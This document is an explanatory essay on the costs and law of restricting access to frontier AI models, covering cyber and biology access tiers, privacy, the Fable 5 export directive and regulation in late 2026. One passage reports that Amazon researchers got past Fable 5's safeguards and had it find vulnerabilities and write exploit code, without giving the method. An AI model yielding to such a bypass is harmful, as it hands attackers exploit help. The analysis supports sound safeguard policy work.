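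Foreign users had several ways around the rule. An Australian programmer published Fortify, a free program that turned the export version of Netscape into the full one. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the software. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

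In January 2000 the US government let companies export most consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. American firms had complained for years that export controls were losing them sales to foreign rivals without keeping strong encryption from anybody. Online shopping also needed strong encryption.

But the weak versions stayed in use. Web servers and browsers had to communicate with export-grade products, so programmers had written support for the short keys into both, and much of this code was still running 15 years later. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the site offered a 512-bit export-grade key, a size the old rules allowed for a different type of encryption. Faulty browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted it. The attacker could then break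 the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing power, and read the traffic.

Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on encryption keys. Many websites relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of preparation on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They estimated that this exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites. Many of the people at risk were Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken.

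A developer that hosts its own model can avoid this more easily, because it can delete an old access mode from its servers and leave nobody running it. The danger is greater for reduced models that people download and build into other products, since those copies may stay in use long after the reason for the reduction has gone. Another difference is that short keys exposed the customer's own messages, while a reduced AI model only withholds help. But withholding help can leave a maintainer about as exposed if they need it to find a flaw before a criminal does.

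## When is a restriction worth what it costs legitimate users?

A restriction can cause harm as well as prevent it, because a software maintainer who can't use a strong model may leave a flaw unfixed that a criminal later exploits. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the problem that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios.

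The Value Ratio compares the harm that misuse would do with the benefit of legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each of them:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

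Multiplied together, they give the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the benefit that it destroys. A result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it. (The paper once defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but its equation and its reasoning both treat a higher figure as better.)

A restriction can harm or benefit people other than the users it restricts. If developers shut academics out of the leading models, for example, society becomes less able to find out what is wrong with those models. Preventing misuse can also benefit many people. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful for everyone.

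### A break-even calculation

Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and 100 malicious ones apply for access to a model. The developer's screening admits 95% of the legitimate applicants and 2% of the malicious ones, so it excludes 500 and 98 respectively. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Let B be the average benefit of giving a legitimate user access, and H the average harm a malicious user would do with it. Ignoring administrative costs, screening is worthwhile if 98 × H is greater than 500 × B, or when H is more than 5.1 times B. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios lead to the same threshold. Multiplying the Targetedness Ratio (98% ÷ 5% = 19.6) by the ratio of malicious to legitimate applicants (1/100) and by H/B gives 0.196 × H/B, which exceeds 1 when H/B exceeds 5.1.

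The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Case | Legitimate users' benefit lost | Malicious users stopped | Break-even H/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 × B | 98 | 5.1 |
| Half the malicious users have an equally good substitute | 500 × B | 49 | 10.2 |
| Half the excluded legitimate users have one too | 250 × B | 49 | 5.1 |
| Original example, but paperwork costs each admitted user 1% of the benefit | 595 × B | 98 | 6.1 |
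| Original example, but with only 10 malicious applicants | 500 × B | 9.8 | 51 |

Legitimate and malicious users can both turn to open-weight models when access to another model is restricted, but legitimate users may find it harder to switch. A hospital, unlike a criminal, may have rules against running a model downloaded from the internet.

The average can also mislead a developer deciding how strict to be. Suppose a tougher check would admit 90% of legitimate applicants and 1% of malicious ones. It would exclude 1,000 legitimate applicants and 99 malicious ones, so it would break even if H were about 10 times B. But compared with the original check, it would turn away 500 more legitimate applicants to stop one more malicious one, so the extra strictness is worthwhile only if H is more than 500 times B.

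In biology, H could be that high. If one malicious applicant in 10,000 could use the model to kill a million people, the average harm would be 100 deaths per malicious applicant, even though nearly all of them would fail. Nobody knows the real probability, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the restriction.

### Toxins, images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that make restricting a capability more likely to be worthwhile: measures later in the Misuse Chain don't work well enough, the harm is large, and a control exists that has little effect on legitimate use. They don't try to estimate the numbers for real cases.

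A restriction can be worthwhile when the harm from misuse is large compared with the benefits, or large in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that edited photos of people to make them look naked, did more harm than good, so a restriction that made it useless would be no loss. Drug-discovery models probably do more good than harm, but a new chemical weapon would be so destructive that it is worth spending heavily on a precise control.

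The most precise controls often help others trace a harmful output instead of blocking it. Logs and hidden marks, for example, do this without restricting honest users. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection works best when its details stay secret, much as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. But an honest user who triggers a hidden rule can't find out what to change.

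Models that predict toxins, such as MegaSyn, meet all three conditions. A chemical attack is hard to defend against, punishment comes too late for the victims, and a toxicity limit on a hosted model would leave most drug research unaffected.

A prompt filter meant to prevent harmful images might block any mention of "breast stroke" yet allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to produce many more false alarms than correct detections. They prefer watermarks, which let social media platforms label or remove fake images, and fingerprints, which link an image to a particular copy of a model.

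Phishing is the hardest of the three to restrict at the model, because a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email. A motivated attacker could also fine-tune a model to write such messages. Anderljung and Hazell still support logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly, but they think protecting the recipient may work better. For instance, a mail filter can flag a sender whose address closely resembles one in the recipient's contacts, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Detecting AI-written text was less promising. A 2023 OpenAI classifier detected 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. The ratio of those rates is 2.9, compared with 19.6 for the screening in the invented example.

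### Promoting, managing or denying access

Cybersecurity differs from toxin prediction because so many defenders need the same ability as the attackers. A 2025 scheme called differential access therefore asks developers to consider which defenders could safely use a capability, as well as who might misuse it. It offers three approaches:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
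|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low-risk capabilities, including those that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with incentives for important defenders | Little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some high-risk capabilities | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Hard to run, and may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that would give small criminal groups the power of a state | A few closely monitored defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if attackers get a similar model |

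Whether a restriction is justified depends on the model's skill, the defenders and the developer's goal. The scheme measures skill on a scale based on AISI's, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score on any kind of task, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another counts as a 5.

Defenders differ in maturity, meaning how well they can use a model and keep it secure, and in criticality, meaning how much depends on them. A company that makes an operating system usually has both, since it can protect its credentials and its repairs reach millions of people. A water utility is critical but may have few security staff, so direct access might do it little good and its account would be easier to steal. The scheme would help such defenders indirectly, through their software suppliers or a testing service. With a testing service,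 a government or developer keeps control of the strongest model, uses it to attack the utility's systems with permission, and gives the utility the results.

Even "deny by default" gives some defenders access. If no defenders could use the model, a state that stole or built a similar one would find every target unprepared, a situation known in the scheme as an "offensive overhang". Project Glasswing began close to "deny by default" and moved towards managed access as Anthropic admitted more organisations.

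A skill score is only a rough guide to risk because it doesn't measure how many attackers would use the model or how fast defenders could make repairs. In the break-even example, changing only the number of attackers moved the threshold tenfold.

### What blocked questions cost

Restrictions also affect people who never apply for certification, because a classifier can block an innocent question from anyone. In August 2026, Axios reported that the leading models were refusing a high share of many defenders' requests. Defenders may then waste time rewording a request, give up on the task, or switch to an open-weight model. If they switch, the developer loses a customer and can no longer see what they are doing.

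Wybitul argues that in pathogen biology even a very crude system would place little burden on legitimate users. Requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, Wybitul estimates, and would deter at least some decomposition attacks. Wybitul considers the knowledge worth guarding, citing a study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

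The 0.85% comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul took the narrowest topics and kept those whose names contained any of 13 fragments, such as "virus", "genom", "neuro" and "infect". Wybitul then excluded topics that matched any of four other terms, including "tweet", presumably because people also ask for help with viral tweets, and "nutri", which would exclude advice on dietary protein. The remaining topics made up 0.85% of the dataset. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

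The estimate could be too high or too low. "Neuro" and "genet" match many conversations that have nothing to do with pathogens. But the dataset leaves out business customers and API users, who probably include drug companies. It also counts conversations rather than individual queries, so it could miss a question about a virus in a conversation mainly about something else.

A low average burden can also fall heavily on a few people. If 1,000 people ask 100 questions each, 0.85% is 850 questions, and eight or nine virologists could account for all of them. The burden on these users depends on the check. Wybitul puts a basic identity check at under $2 per person, paid once, which is trivial for a professional who then gets proper answers. A biosafety certificate is a much bigger obstacle for a student without one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for advanced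 capabilities through the company's separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Independent researchers and poorer countries

Screening tends to exclude particular kinds of people, whereas the break-even calculation treats the 500 excluded users as average. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no company registration or security certificate, yet their repairs could protect more people than a typical certified firm's. The loss from excluding this volunteer would be much greater than B.

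O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that OpenAI's certified access protects companies that can afford it, while the open-source projects they rely on lack corporate security budgets. Maintainers of those projects may get the findings but not the tool. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI said researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

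Price excludes people too. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that high costs and changing rules made it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently. Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 begin at $8 for every million tokens a customer sends (input) and $40 for every million the model writes (output). At those prices, a code review that used 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens would cost $600, which a bank could easily afford but a volunteer might not.

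Security experts told Axios that defending against AI-driven attacks doesn't require the most advanced models. The experience of Claude Security customers, who quickly patched many flaws with a publicly available model, supports this. Developers can also run a restricted model for users and share the results. By April, OpenAI had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Scanning helps maintainers learn about flaws, but it doesn't help independent researchers study new methods of attack.

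Some people who are denied access accept the restriction. Willison, an independent developer who had no access to Mythos Preview, wrote that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". But this argument supports only a temporary restriction, and it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

Scientists in poorer countries may be unable to qualify if the required certificate doesn't exist where they work. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, review these applicants individually. This is sensible, but manual review takes staff time, and developers have the least commercial reason to pay for it where they expect few customers. Individual review also can't help people whom a government excludes by nationality.

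### Identity checks and retained data

Willison (2026) noted in April that individuals had to send Persona a photo of a government-issued ID to join OpenAI's programme. An honest researcher therefore has to trust another company with a document that an identity thief would want.

The prompts may be even more sensitive. If a bank asks a model about weaknesses in its own systems, a thief who obtained those conversations would have a guide to attacking the bank. Anthropic usually retains conversations for 30 days, which limits how long they are exposed, but that is when the bank is least likely to have finished fixing the weaknesses.

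Wybitul proposes protecting users' privacy with clear policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving system for studying how people use its models. This would reduce how much staff see in routine monitoring. But Wybitul also wants identity checks to leave an audit trail for investigators, who need to know which person asked which question, so the system can't hide this information from everyone.

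Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards go further by leaving the data with the customer. That suits a bank better than an individual researcher, who may have nowhere suitable to store it. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose use it couldn't see, especially those who came through another company's platform. So users often have to give up some privacy to get the strongest capabilities.

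### Power and profit

When developers choose which defenders get their best models, they also influence which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in an industry that had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview before it extended the programme to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. Lobbying favours applicants who already have contacts at the developer, and a security firm can use two months of earlier access to build a better product than its rivals.

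Developers also profit from selective access. Axios pointed out that it let both companies earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public. According to Shao, the research firm Gartner expected spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and the company had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. A developer that sells cybersecurity models gains when customers fear attacks, so outsiders have reason to check its warnings against independent tests such as AISI's.

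However, a profit motive doesn't show that the restriction is unnecessary, and scarcity isn't clearly good for business. Every customer a developer turns away is a lost sale that a competitor may win. By November, Google was offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards through the Fairwind Program, so a security company that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI or Google.

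Competition helps applicants less when all three companies would reject them for the same reason, such as having no registered business. Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would help them more. If a government made the decisions instead, it might also shut out legitimate users. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, dozens of security leaders warned that the restriction could weaken the country's defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

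### Howard's case against restriction

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restricting AI could itself endanger society. He was responding to proposals to license the development of the most capable models, but much of his argument also applies to access tiers.

One argument against rules that demand safety is that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they could guarantee it of a computer or a pen. Such rules would therefore push developers to keep the full model for themselves and give the public a narrow interface. People inside the company could fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build better models, while everyone else fell behind.

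Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone who wants wealth or power will try to get a full model. Rich organisations can train their own, which Howard expected to cost about $100 million. Others can steal one, bribe or blackmail people to get one, or work their way into senior positions at a company that has one. The rich and the ruthless would end up with the technology, leaving the people who need to defend themselves without it. Howard adds that enforcing limits on training would mean monitoring personal computers, because people could train a model together over the internet.

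Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. The law would hold users responsible for harm, and they would have to disclose any plan to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and sometimes pass a safety check first. Governments would also directly secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. Howard considers securing those machines a much smaller task than controlling the world's computers.

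Events since 2023 have supported only part of this argument. Open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within months, so no small group of companies has kept full access to itself for long. This makes permanent concentration look less likely, but it also makes restrictions less effective. Certification also offers a middle way between the full model and the narrow public interface. A certified tester can get help with exploits but still can't inspect or change the weights.

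The break-even calculation depends on how much harm each attacker can do as well as on how few attackers there are. Howard is surely right that most people would use powerful AI to create and protect, but punishment after the fact may not deter an attacker the police can't reach, and it can't undo an epidemic. In biology, thousands of well-equipped defenders might still need months to produce a vaccine. Howard's argument is stronger for software, where an outsider who finds a flaw can often help repair it the same day.

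### Broad access or a narrow start

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same problem in April 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it feared severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, Fortune (2026) reported. The company said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, but first had to develop better safeguards, which it planned to test on a less dangerous Opus model.

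A week later, OpenAI announced it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate decisions over time. According to Axios, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

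Comparing the two numbers exaggerates the difference, because most of OpenAI's thousands would get existing models with fewer refusals, while Anthropic's 40 organisations got its strongest model. At first, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its more permissive model, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Still, each policy makes sense under different assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrow programme admits 40 defenders and no attackers, while a broad one admits 5,000 defenders and two attackers. If every defender benefits equally, the broad programme is better as long as the harm done by each attacker is less than 2,480 times the benefit to each defender. Assuming the harm stays below that limit is plausible for a model that mainly speeds up familiar work, but riskier for one that finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself.

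Defenders don't benefit equally, though. If the first 40 include the makers of the most widely used operating systems and browsers, they may provide a large share of the total benefit. This is the best argument for a narrow start, but it applies only while those companies are making the most urgent repairs.

By November the two companies' access policies had almost reversed. Anthropic was letting security teams apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks.

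How soon general applications open matters more than the size of the first group. Anthropic took six months, from April to October, to open Mythos to general applications. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a defender who had to wait for applications to open got little of the head start that the restriction was meant to provide.

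## What do governments require, permit or forbid?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for who could use their models, and until June 2026 governments mostly did not intervene. That month the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, then withdrew the order within three weeks. Most of the law in force in December requires developers to disclose and reduce risks but lets them decide who gets access.

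### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an order giving US agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to set a threshold of cyber skill, and any model above it would count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order's provisions on the framework do not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

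A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 as a public version of Mythos, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

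The government cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The researchers had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

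Anthropic replied that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. This is a good answer about those flaws, but it doesn't settle how much further someone could have pushed the technique, which is what would have worried an official who was hearing of it for the first time.

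Two days after the order, 54 security professionals wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift it. They argued that any secure programming assistant must be able to spot insecure code, and that rival models could do so too (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They also thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. William Wright, head of Closed Door Security, hadn't signed the letter and took the jailbreak more seriously, but he also thought cutting off access so abruptly would create chaos.

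On 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*), so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials were apparently more willing to rely on knowing who the users were than on Anthropic's classifiers.

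Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

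Anthropic had also trained the new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, though it interrupted innocent programming work more often. But according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what had changed to meet the government's concern about foreign nationals. A better classifier would not have removed the danger if the danger was foreigners having access at all.

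### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. It had never sent one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

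Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The administration said it feared that foreign military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models. But Commerce applied the order to all foreign nationals, so a French hospital's security team lost access because of a rule about military intelligence. The letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

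A bigger difficulty is that the model never left the country. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But if a French engineer working in Boston asks Fable 5 to repair a program, the engineer receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The Harvard Law Review essay gives reasons to doubt that this counts as a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't reveal a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible, but the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, the form of software that a computer runs, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

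The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would also match the danger more closely, since it would restrict particular answers and leave ordinary use alone. Commerce's letter instead required a licence for the models themselves.

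A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects a model's answers as informational material. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

### Voluntary review after June

The government can also limit access without an order. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because officials had asked it to. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

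Officials discussed the planned framework with leading technology companies at the White House on 4 August. It would exempt lower-cost open models from vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers some trouble, but review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

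The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the companies that had read the rules were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework.

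The arrangement was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and lists questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models it covers and whether a developer in the scheme may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety testing because AISI, which has tested Anthropic's classifiers, is a British government body.

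Anthropic has promised the US government more than the framework calls for. It offered early access to both its models and its safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Government evaluators can therefore try to break a classifier before the public gets the model it protects.

Officials also help decide who gets in, through joint review of applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. The government may know things about an applicant that a passport check can't reveal, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's guide to the programme doesn't specify whether officials can veto an applicant, or what a foreign electricity company should expect from a review by American officials.

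The June executive order also tried to widen access by telling the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These defenders are the least likely to get through a demanding certification process on their own. The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities and decide which repairs are most urgent. The clearinghouse could reduce the backlog of reports that Project Glasswing caused, provided the maintainers also get help with the repairs.

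### The law in December 2026

Few of the rules below require a developer to check who is using its model.

| Measure | Status | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| US export licences for advanced chips | Binding | Restrict sales to China and certain other countries, and some remote use |
| US export category for model weights | Abandoned and not enforced | Would have required licences to send closed weights abroad |
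| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn 30 June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals; Commerce can reimpose it |
| US framework for reviewing frontier models | Voluntary | Early government testing and joint choice of trusted partners |
| US identity checks by cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, not final a year later | Would have covered foreign customers |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Developers must publish their safety measures and follow them |
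| New York's frontier AI law | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must reduce serious risks by means they choose |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Lists vetted access as one suitable measure |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Binding | Providers must verify users' identities |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing and shared alerts |

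American controls are strictest on hardware. Exporters have needed licences to send the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the November 2026 rule extended licensing to some remote use. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would also have capped chip exports to many countries and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

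The Harvard Law Review essay treats the category for model weights as gone, while Reddie describes it as a requirement that Commerce doesn't enforce. Either way, a year later Commerce had no working control designed for AI models, which helps explain why it relied instead on a regulation about military intelligence. The category would also have exempted open-weight models, since export rules don't cover information that anyone can obtain.

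The proposed rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from the 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, but the Commerce Department had not made them final by the time Biden left office. Neither requirement would have covered American criminals or required providers to check customers' purposes.

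California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law doesn't require them to vet users. But they face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer that includes user vetting in its framework risks a penalty if it quietly stops vetting. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours.

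The federal government may yet override such laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM links the June order to one from December 2025 on replacing state AI laws with a national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily displace some state AI laws. It also noted that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

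The EU AI Act goes further than any American statute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's law begins to apply at ten times that number. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

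The Act doesn't require developers to certify users. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives more specific advice, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists measures that may be suitable, including most of the methods in use today: filtering training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse, limiting an interface to vetted users at first, and holding back the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

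China requires AI providers to identify nearly all their users, but almost none of those users have to prove they are qualified. Its 2023 rules on synthetic media make providers verify a user's real identity, for example through a phone number, before the user can publish anything. This helps the authorities trace a user but doesn't show the person's qualifications. Under rules on generative AI from the same year, providers must pass a security assessment if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. These rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a foreigner who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't have to identify themselves to anyone.

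### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

Both a company and a government can act quickly against a hosted model. Commerce's letter took effect the day it arrived. But a government gets this speed by skipping its usual procedure, as the fate of the cloud rule shows. Its measures also tend to be broader. Anthropic can block one account or one kind of request, whereas the June order took away a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

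Companies know more about what users are doing, while governments know more about foreign intelligence services and can compare models from several developers. The two have to share what they know before either acts, but in June the government acted before this exchange was complete. Anthropic said that at first it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and officials got its comparison with other models after they had imposed the ban.

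Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each one on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same. A government could use the scale to decide when to step in, though it would have reason to check the scores developers give their own models.

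Reddie warns that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology while their commercial incentives conflict with that role. That is a strong argument for public control, since voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it. But those remedies depend on the public knowing what the government did. Just Security pointed out that Commerce's silence encouraged speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported. Before Anthropic went public, Fortune (2026) described the possibility of the government switching off the company's models at will as a threat to the share sale. A company in that position may agree to government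 requests that it could legally refuse.

Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The EU has something close to this. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model, open a dialogue with its developer, then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer for refusing. These powers date from August 2026. Using them takes longer than sending a letter, which would be a drawback if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak. A statute could address this by allowing an emergency suspension that expires unless officials publish their reasons within a few days.

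A company's terms apply to its customers in every country. A government can reach users abroad by giving orders to the company, as the United States did, but foreign customers then depend on decisions they have no say in. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their foreign staff could reach the models even indirectly, such as through a sales tool that sends requests to Claude. An employer may find it simpler to choose a model that no government can switch off, and many of those are Chinese open-weight models with no access controls.

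International agreement could close some of these gaps, but little exists so far. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.
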